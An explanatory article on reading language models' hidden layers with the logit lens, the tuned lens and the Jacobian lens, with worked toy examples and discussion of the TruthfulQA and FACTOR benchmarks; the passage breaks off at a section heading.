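# Reading truthfulness and uncertainty from a language model's hidden layers: the logit lens, layer-contrast decoding and probes

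## How a language model builds its prediction, and what could be read along the way

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a stack of layers of the same design. Each layer passes lists of numbers to the next, and anyone running the model can save and examine them. Some researchers use these numbers to see how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Others use them to choose better words than the final prediction would give, or to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

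Language models write fluent text that is false or has no support, which the field calls hallucination, and the false sentences look much like the true ones. A warning sign inside the network would take little extra computation, since the model already produces the internal numbers each time it runs. But reading those numbers requires the model's weights (its learned parameters), which companies with closed models do not release. For this reason, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) used only open models in *Steering off Course*, where they tested ways of altering model behaviour from the inside on up to 36 models.

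### One token position, from embedding to probabilities

The example below follows the last token, "of", in the unfinished sentence "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of". The steps are the standard ones described in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "of" becomes that token's starting vector. Apart from information about word order, this vector is the same for every "of" in every text.

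Each layer then adds two vectors to it. The attention sublayer supplies a weighted mix of information from the tokens so far, so that "mirror" and "seven years" can now affect what stands at "of". The feed-forward sublayer transforms what is already at this position, without looking at the others. For layer *l*:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here a(l) is the attention output, f(l) is the feed-forward output, and h(l) is the hidden state, the model's vector for this position after layer *l*. Every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

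After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one column per vocabulary token, so the result is one raw score, or logit, per token. A token gets a high logit when the hidden state points in the direction of that token's column. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If "bad", "good" and "marriage" were the only candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

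A decoding rule picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure to predict the next one.

Intermediate hidden states can be legible because the final hidden state is a sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution. In a model with 32 layers, the hidden state after layer 16 is the part of that sum accumulated so far. It has the same number of entries as the final state, so the unembedding matrix can be applied to it directly, and if the remaining layers add only modest corrections, the scores will resemble the final ones. The logit lens applies the model's own output step early in this way. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) rely on the same property in *DoLa*, a method for choosing words by comparing layers.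 They argue that residual connections make hidden states evolve gradually. If each layer replaced the vector outright, there would be no reason for the coordinates at layer 16 to match those the unembedding matrix uses.

This makes early reading plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works. Ordinary training scores only the final prediction, so a middle layer doesn't have to write in a form that the output matrix can use. It may store information in directions that the matrix ignores until a later layer converts it, or add material that a later layer cancels. A garbled reading from layer 16 is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent.

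### Four questions about the same vector

Papers in this area often move between four questions without distinguishing them: what information a hidden state contains, what the model will say, whether what it says is true, and how uncertain the model is. The mirror example shows how much the answers can differ.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied that you smash a mirror, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues recorded only the answers, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose that the largest model gave its reply a probability of 95%, and that a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could detect from the hidden state behind that reply that the sentence is folklore. The model would then be stating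 a false superstition with little uncertainty, by its probabilities, even though its hidden state contains the information that it is a superstition.

Each question also calls for different evidence. What a state contains depends partly on the reader, because a powerful enough classifier can extract things that the model's later layers never use. Running the model shows what it will say. Whether the answer is true depends on facts about mirrors, so inspecting vectors cannot settle it without a check against the world at some point. Lin and colleagues noted that the interpretability research of 2021 offered no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it does not give, and they designed their benchmark not to need one.

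### Putting numbers on uncertainty and error

Entropy measures uncertainty by how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed, and is expressed in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95-to-5 split, as in the mirror case if it had only two possible answers, has about 0.29 bits.

Two further measures compare distributions, such as the predictions read from two layers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q* is the average, under *p*, of log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. Swapping *p* and *q* changes its value, and it becomes infinite if *q* gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under *p*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and always finite. It is the mean of two KL divergences, one from *p* and one from *q*, each to the average of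 *p* and *q*. With base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 to 1.

None of these numbers depends on whether an answer is right. Two other measures do, and both require someone to mark a set of answers as right or wrong first. Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level, and if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, a wrong answer) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

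A score can do well on either calibration or AUROC and fail on the other. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for every answer. Halving every score of a good detector leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore ranks answers well, but a score of 0.8 from it may not correspond to an 80% probability.

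A model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Asked for the birth year of an obscure nineteenth-century mayor, a model may spread its probability over several decades, and more training text on the mayor would narrow the spread. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) arises when several continuations are acceptable. A flat distribution over colours is appropriate after "My favourite colour is", and further training would not and should not remove it. Entropy is high in both cases, so it cannot by itself distinguish them. Entropy is low when the model has learned a common error well, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

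### TruthfulQA

That last kind of failure is the subject of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Later work on hidden states uses it heavily. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because people often write them. Other errors occur because the model hasn't learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643). The researchers produced 437 of the questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They then used what they had learned to write the other 380, which they did not filter.

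The largest models Lin and colleagues tested were generally the least truthful. To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question so that it became ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these controls. This is decent evidence that the myths themselves lowered the larger models' scores. The trend has since ended. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators report that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models trained only to predict text seem to improve with size.

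In the main version of the test, the model writes a full-sentence answer, which is marked for truthfulness and informativeness. The truthfulness standard is strict, so a claim that holds only within a tradition or belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. But an answer is truthful as long as it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" scores 1.0 for truth, even if the model could have produced the right answer under another prompt. The informativeness mark penalizes this reply, which scores 0.1 on a question that has an answer, below the cut-off of 0.5. Chuang and colleagues point out that a model that gave this reply to everything would be 100% truthful and 0% informative.

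The default prompt includes a sample question about the square root of a banana, answered with "I have no comment." The "helpful" prompt tells the model to give that reply unless it is completely certain. Switching the largest GPT-3 from the default prompt to the helpful one raised its truthful answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Nearly all of the gain in truthful answers therefore came from uninformative ones. The human participant's answers were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

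Marking free text is laborious. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 to imitate their truth judgements, and it agreed with them 90 to 96% of the time, but OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3-based evaluation, as Da Silva and colleagues note. Much work therefore relies on a multiple-choice version. In its original form the model never sees a list of options. The program feeds in each reference answer separately, as a continuation of the question, and records the probability that the model gives it. Three scores follow:

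- **MC1** sets one correct answer against the false ones, and the model scores 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. *LoFiT* (2024) describes the calculation in these terms.
- **MC2** uses all the true and false reference answers, scales their probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the share that falls on the true ones.
- **MC3** is the fraction of true answers that score above every false answer, in the wording of *CHAIR* (2025). Other papers phrase it more loosely.

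All three scores are averages over questions. Suppose one question has two true answers with scaled probabilities of 0.40 and 0.15, and two false answers with 0.25 and 0.20. MC2 is 0.55, the sum for the true answers. MC3 is 0.5, because only the first true answer is more probable than both false ones. MC1 is 1 if the first true answer is the designated one and 0 if the second is. Because MC1 can only be 0 or 1 for each question, a small shift in probability can flip it.

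Small differences in scores on this benchmark may not be meaningful. Lin and colleagues estimate that people would dispute their marking on 2 to 6% of questions, and with 817 questions, sampling alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 1.7 points. A bigger problem is that the answer options can give away the correct one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators traced the problem to tests that show all the options together, because several false answers may be paraphrases of one another, which makes the odd one out a good guess. They now recommend a version with one true and one false answer. They think past results probably still hold, since nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version than on the old one.

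Scoring each answer separately stops the model from using the odd-one-out trick, but a classifier trained on the answers can still learn from their surface features. According to *judging by the cover*, an undated audit, six such features, including word count and whether an answer opens with a negation, still help to tell true answers from false ones in the two-answer version, again without the question.

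### FACTOR

The other recurring benchmark tests facts inside running prose. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) cut a document before a chosen sentence and offer that sentence alongside three false variants. In one example, a man named Donne becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after finishing a term in the Cook Islands. The false variants include one that changes the year to 1987, one in which he declines the post, and one that puts the appointment before his term. The model passes if the true sentence has the highest average log-probability per token. Without averaging, a longer sentence would tend to lose to a shorter one because its probability is the product of more numbers below 1.

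InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, wrote the variants. Automatic filters then removed those that didn't contradict the original or that read badly. In hand-checked samples, 97 to 98% of the variants were false. There are 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from expert question-and-answer pairs. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of the models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested, all from 2022 or earlier, scored 58.0% on Wikipedia and 68.1% on news.

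FACTOR's errors, such as the claim that Donne took office in 1987, are machine-made edits and not common beliefs, so a model fails mainly because it lacks the fact. In TruthfulQA, the fact competes with a popular misconception. Unlike TruthfulQA's answers, FACTOR's four sentences share most of their words, and the error may be a single token. A technique could therefore plausibly help on one benchmark and have no effect on the other.

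## The logit lens: decoding intermediate states with the model's own output layer

The logit lens gives the prediction a model would make if it stopped after a chosen layer. It takes the hidden state h(l) at one token position and passes it through the model's final normalisation, its unembedding matrix W_U and softmax:

p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

Every part of the formula comes from the model, so there is nothing to train. One run of the model produces a hidden state for every layer and token position, and researchers usually show the results as a grid with the most probable token in each cell. At the last layer, the formula is the model's ordinary output step, so its result must match the model's actual probabilities. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions can backfire, uses this match as a check on every prompt.

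### Setting the later layers to zero

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the residual stream. The final state is the state after layer *l* plus everything that the later layers add. If u(k) is the sum of layer *k*'s attention and feed-forward outputs, then in a model with L layers:

h(L) = h(l) + u(l+1) + u(l+2) + … + u(L)

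The model's real output is softmax(W_U norm(h(L))). Substituting the sum for h(L) gives an exact expression for the output in terms of the intermediate state, and setting every u to zero turns it into the logit lens. The lens is therefore a good approximation when the remaining updates are small, or when they leave the ranking of the tokens alone. (The plain sum holds for models that normalise the input to each sublayer and leave the stream itself untouched. Most current models do.)

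In a toy model with no normalisation, each hidden state has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". The model computes a token's logit by multiplying its vector by the hidden state entry by entry and adding the results.

| Hidden state | Logits: Paris, Rome, the | Probabilities: Paris, Rome, the |
|---|---|---|
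| Early (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Middle (1.5, 0.5) | 3, 1, 2 | 67%, 9%, 24% |
| Final (2.5, 0) | 5, 0, 2.5 | 92%, 1%, 8% |
| Middle, rotated (−0.5, 1.5) | −1, 3, 1 | 2%, 87%, 12% |

The lens works well in the first three rows, where "Paris" emerges step by step. The last row shows what happens if the model rotates its middle state by 90 degrees and a later layer rotates it back before the output. The final prediction is still "Paris" at 92%, and no information is lost because the rotation is reversible. But the lens gives "Rome" at 87% when it reads the rotated state. A confident lens reading can therefore be an artefact of the coordinates and unrelated to how sure the model is.

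The rotation argument comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the post that introduced the logit lens. The post also gives two reasons why real models mostly keep to one set of coordinates. First, the residual connection makes leaving the vector unchanged the default. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights during training. Two half-size changes incur half the penalty of one full-size change (0.25 + 0.25 against 1), so training favours many small changes over a few large ones.

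### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test passage was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess usually appeared, and the later layers refined it. After "an aut", for instance, an intermediate layer's guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive".

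After "model with 175", the earlier guess "million" gave way to a comma, although the actual next word was "billion". The abandoned guess was the right kind of word, but the readings converge on the model's final answer even when it is wrong. By the middle layers, the model's eventual first choice was often among the leading candidates, though nostalgebraist warned that the candidates could still be in the wrong order and their probabilities poorly calibrated.

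The input token almost vanished from the readings after the first layer. This was surprising because a gradual shift from resembling the input to resembling the output seemed more natural. Part of the effect came from the asymmetry of KL divergence. When nostalgebraist followed two readers' suggestion to compare each layer with the input instead of the output, the jump was much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

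Another test used a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The earlier phrase was available to copy from the start, so someone who saw only the middle layers' readings would have wrongly concluded that the model had missed the repetition. At the position of the first "plasma", the token stayed unusually well preserved. One plausible explanation is that a late attention layer copied the word from there, in which case the middle states at "say" never held it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this late convergence as a general feature of tasks that continue a repeated pattern.

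Nostalgebraist made these observations by eye on a handful of passages and presented them only as such. Nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it is one way of extracting information from the hidden states, and cautioned that they probably hold other information that can't be understood from scores over tokens.

### Models on which the plain lens failed

The lens did much worse on several models from 2021 and 2022. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and that sending each intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding helped only partly. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the readings for GPT-Neo-2.7B are uninterpretable before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and on OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. On both, the top-ranked token in more than half of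 the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token. This is the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2, so the same grid can show different kinds of information in different models.

The logit lens can be biased even when its output is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, because its errors on individual sentences would cancel out. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, most layers scored around 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of the probability it has in the final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the large difference in model size.

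The skew makes it harder to read the sequence of readings as a record of how the model updates its prediction. Belrose and colleagues point out that an observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. If the lens always gives too little probability to certain tokens in the middle layers, their later rise reflects that bias as well as any new evidence the model has processed.

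Three separate things can go wrong:

- **The later updates do not average out to zero.** In the toy model, the layers after the middle add (1, −0.5). If they added this same vector after every text, the model could rely on it as a fixed offset, and every middle reading would underrate "Paris". Adding the average update back in would solve the problem.
- **The coordinates drift from layer to layer.** Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices. The toy rotation is an extreme case of drift, and a fixed offset cannot repair it: adding (1, −0.5) to the rotated state gives (0.5, 1), for which "Rome" still has the highest logit.
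- **A few entries have enormous variance.** The literature calls them outlier or rogue dimensions, and they are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. The smooth drift becomes visible only after their removal, which is a good reason to treat the two problems as distinct.

Normalisation is one way an outlier can distort a reading. Suppose the toy model's middle state has a third entry that no token's vector uses, and the model divides the state by its root mean square, as many current models do. If the third entry is 0, "Paris" gets 69%. If it is 30, the division shrinks the two useful entries almost to nothing, and "Paris" drops to 35%, barely above chance among three tokens. Later lenses correct such mismatches before decoding by applying a learned map for each layer, called a translator.

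### What a list of tokens leaves out

The logit lens would miss some information even if every layer used the same coordinates. The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions in the hidden state far more than others, and Rai and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Cancedda which found that the strongly amplified directions dominate the lens's output. Information in the weakly amplified directions barely affects the logits.

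The logit lens is also limited to the model's vocabulary. Some token always scores highest, even if the state encodes nothing that has a name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) therefore describes the labels at intermediate layers as nearest-neighbour assignments. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which uses the lens to decode hidden computation, lists hard cases that include concepts that never surface as words and intermediate results that no token can express, such as a probability distribution.

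Even where a suitable word exists, the match may be poor. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the sentence "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where a high score for "bug" could mean that the state represents either a software fault or an insect. The lens also scores synonyms and translations as unrelated tokens, even when the model treats them alike. It barely works for some scripts. Llama 3 breaks the Devanagari characters used for Hindi into byte-level fragments, so Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) illustrated *The Latin Substrate* with the older Llama 2, which keeps each character whole.

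### Where in the stack current models become readable

In studies from 2025 and 2026 on open models, intermediate states are readable in roughly the second half of the network, and often only in the last third. The range depends on what counts as readable.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how closely the lens agrees with the final output. On Llama 3.1 70B, the KL divergence between the two starts to fall around the middle of the network, and the overlap between their top five tokens rises sharply at about the same point. Other measurements suggest why the change happens there. Layers in the second half, apart from the last few, add much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping them has very little effect on the predictions for later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly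 refines the current prediction. The lens leaves out the remaining layers' updates, which does least harm when those updates are only refinements. Most of these results come from ten examples in a set of school mathematics problems, though the paper reports the main ones for other Llama and Qwen models too.

A stricter test is whether the lens shows words that could answer the question. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence about how two people are related. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to supply "daughter" as her relation to Michael. They added up the probability that the lens gives to 14 kinship words at each layer. In models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, this total became very high around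 two thirds of the way through the layers. The position was consistent within each model family. The kinship words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, so a layer number that works for one model may be useless for another.

For individual words, the threshold can come even later. In the 28-layer model of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 and rises only in layers 22 to 27. Gurgurov and colleagues measured only the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 and another multilingual model family, Aya, because they had found coherent readings there. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which adapts the method to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, loosely describes layers 5 to 15 as establishing the semantic context and layers 20 to 30 as settling the exact word, but it illustrates this with a single task. *Reading Between the Dots* concludes that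 the lens is unreliable for early layers.

However, the decoded answers can get worse in later layers. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the probability on kinship words dipped again in the final layers and the distribution spread out. They suggest that these layers may be improving calibration as well as refining the answer. The most striking case is Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest stories, which require ten steps. At some intermediate layers, the lens's top token was correct up to 50% of the time, but the model's actual output was correct only 10% of the time and was often a blank line to fill in. Part of this drop may be because the researchers left out the chat format that the model is designed for.

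### Readable words and words the model uses

A token can rank first in a lens reading without affecting what the model does next. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe the effect on its output.

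The standard way to do this is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one hidden state from the first run into the second at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers recompute. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the second about the Colosseum. At the word "Tower" in layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state carries enough information to decide the answer. But the copy includes the entire vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the part that the lens decodes as "Paris" caused the change.

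Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used a narrower edit on Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers. Their prompts have the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The edit removes the part of the hidden state along the direction for "Texas", adds a multiple of it along the direction for "California", and leaves the rest unchanged. The directions came from a corrected lens because those from the plain lens worked less well. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, the answer should change to Sacramento.

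When applied to the city's token at layer 21, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities. The plain logit lens typically shows the state at that token only from layer 22. On the Dallas question, copying in the whole hidden-state vector from a prompt about Oakland stopped having any effect at layer 25, because the later tokens had already received the information. The plain lens thus misses Texas at most of the layers where it affects the answer, and first shows it shortly before that effect ends.

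The lens also shows the state at the last token of the prompt, typically from layer 25. The same edit at that token produced the new capital in at most 8% of the American pairs. In the Dallas case the model answered "California" instead, so the edit affected the output but did not change which state's capital the model looked up. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the information at the city token and does not use the readable copy at the last token for this. The contrast between the two positions is convincing, but it comes from one small model, one prompt format and only questions the model answered correctly.

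The same caution applies to answers that appear before a model writes out its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked the model to think step by step and searched the earlier positions for its eventual answer, counting only correctly answered questions. Somewhere before the first word of reasoning, the logit lens ranked that answer first for 89% of questions about a single fact, 39% of those that combine two facts and 53% of those that need several steps. For these questions, a plausible wrong answer came first at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer came first only 7% of the time, less often than a wrong one. The researchers did not edit these early answers to test whether the model relied on them, so the results don't establish that it had decided before it wrote its reasoning.

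Several recent papers state this limitation outright. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, calls lens readings "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs them with interventions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used trained classifiers instead of a lens on image models trained to count objects, and found that the information that can be decoded from a layer and the information that affects the answer can differ in either direction. In the final layer, the classifiers could recover the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching those positions did change the answer, although the classifiers found little information about the count there.

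## Corrected lenses: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Two newer methods correct for the drifting coordinates and fixed offsets that mislead the logit lens in middle layers. Both apply a correction to the hidden state before the model's own output step. The tuned lens's correction is trained to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, derives its correction from how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's final states. The two often give different words for the same hidden state, because the tuned lens predicts the next token, while the J-lens lists words that the state might lead the model to output now or later.

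### A learned translator for each layer

The translators in the tuned lens are affine maps, which Belrose and colleagues insert between the hidden state and the logit lens:

p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The matrix A(l) changes the coordinates and the vector b(l) adds a constant. Each layer has its own pair, while the model's weights stay fixed. If A(l) is the identity matrix and b(l) is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

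The Paris and Rome example shows what each part repairs. There, rotating the middle state from (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5) made the logit lens favour "Rome" at 87%. The matrix that undoes the rotation swaps the two entries and then flips the sign of the second:

A = [0 1; −1 0], so A(−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 0.5)

That puts "Paris" back at 67%. If the later layers add (1, −0.5) for every text, then setting b = (1, −0.5) corrects the remaining error. The corrected state is (2.5, 0), and "Paris" gets 92%, as in the model's actual output. In a real model, the later layers change the state differently depending on the text, so a translator can only approximate them.

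Belrose and colleagues found A and b by running each model on ordinary text and minimising the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The text needs no labels, because the model's own output is the target. Every translator started as the identity, so training began from the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total, and a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The researchers also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

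Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth on the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it gave readable predictions in the layers where the logit lens had produced only fragments.

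A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too, with a modest rise in perplexity. In Pythia 12B, the penalty for using a translator on the wrong layer was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that drifting coordinates are a large part of what the translators correct.

Translators also still work after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, there was no significant difference.

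The low perplexity in early layers doesn't show that the tuned lens has found a prediction in the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which introduced the J-lens, also describes a tuned lens trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and removing b made its readings almost the same as those of the logit lens. Its whole advantage at those depths therefore came from b, a constant that does not depend on the text. Such a constant can improve the average score simply by favouring common tokens. Belrose and colleagues used different models, but nothing in their loss would prevent the same result.

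### Does the model use the directions that the tuned lens reads?

A trained map can pick up features that correlate with the output but play no part in producing it. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure they call causal basis extraction:

1. Search for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output the most, as measured by KL divergence. Removing a direction means setting the state's component along it to the average over the data.
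2. Search for the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Remove each direction from the model's own hidden state, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

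In a second test, the researchers checked whether the lens and the model respond to changes in the same way. They replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another text, then compared how the two output distributions shifted. On Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

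These are small models, but the result is good evidence that the tuned lens reads features that matter to the output. As with the logit lens, this doesn't show that the words the lens displays are steps in the model's computation.

### What follows from training on the model's own output

The loss trains each translator to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct. In the mirror example, the model gives the superstition a probability of 95%, so every layer's translator is trained to reproduce that figure. A perfect tuned lens would show the error earlier and more clearly than the logit lens does, but it wouldn't indicate that the answer is wrong.

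A prediction read from an early layer can still be more accurate than the final answer. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens was more accurate at some intermediate layer than the model's output. On one of these tasks, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models did better than chance at earlier layers but fell to chance by the final layer. The gain depends on the false examples taking effect late in the network, so it gives no general reason to trust an early layer over a late one.

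The spread of a tuned-lens distribution is also hard to interpret as uncertainty. Suppose two texts produce nearly the same state at layer 5. The model's final distribution is 90% "Paris" and 10% "Rome" on one text, and the reverse on the other. The best forecast from layer 5 is 50% for each city, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the model's final entropy is 0.47 bits on either text. The extra spread reflects what the translator cannot predict from layer 5. In other cases, the model's final distribution might have no spread at all.

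The tuned lens's forecast can also skip the reasoning that leads to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at some layers and ranked lower. The researchers suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. The first appearance of "red" is therefore probably earlier than the point where the model computes the answer.

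### Building the Jacobian lens

The J-lens instead starts by measuring how the final hidden states change when an earlier hidden state is changed very slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in entry *i* of the final state per unit of change in entry *j* of the earlier one.

The toy model's Jacobian can be worked out by hand. The later layers rotate the state back and add (1, −0.5). Raising the first entry of the rotated state by 0.1 lowers the second entry of the final state by 0.1. Raising the second entry by 0.1 raises the first entry of the final state by 0.1. The Jacobian is therefore [0 1; −1 0], the same matrix that repaired the tuned lens. The matrix omits the offset because adding a constant doesn't change how the output responds to changes in the state. Applied to (−0.5, 1.5), the matrix gives (1.5, 0.5) and 67%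 for "Paris". The J-lens recovers the coordinates without training, but it leaves out whatever the later layers add regardless of the state.

Two complications arise in a real transformer. Through attention, a change at one token position can affect the final states at all later positions as well as its own. And because the layers are not linear, the Jacobian differs from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues deal with both by averaging:

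J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over source positions *t*, over all target positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, supplies the Jacobians, so nobody has to nudge the entries one at a time. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is:

p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

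Setting J(l) to the identity gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts to capture the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with the concept's role in that prompt. Their matrices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings. Other choices, such as holding the attention pattern fixed or counting only later positions, made little difference. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses on the tests below.

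### How the three lenses compare

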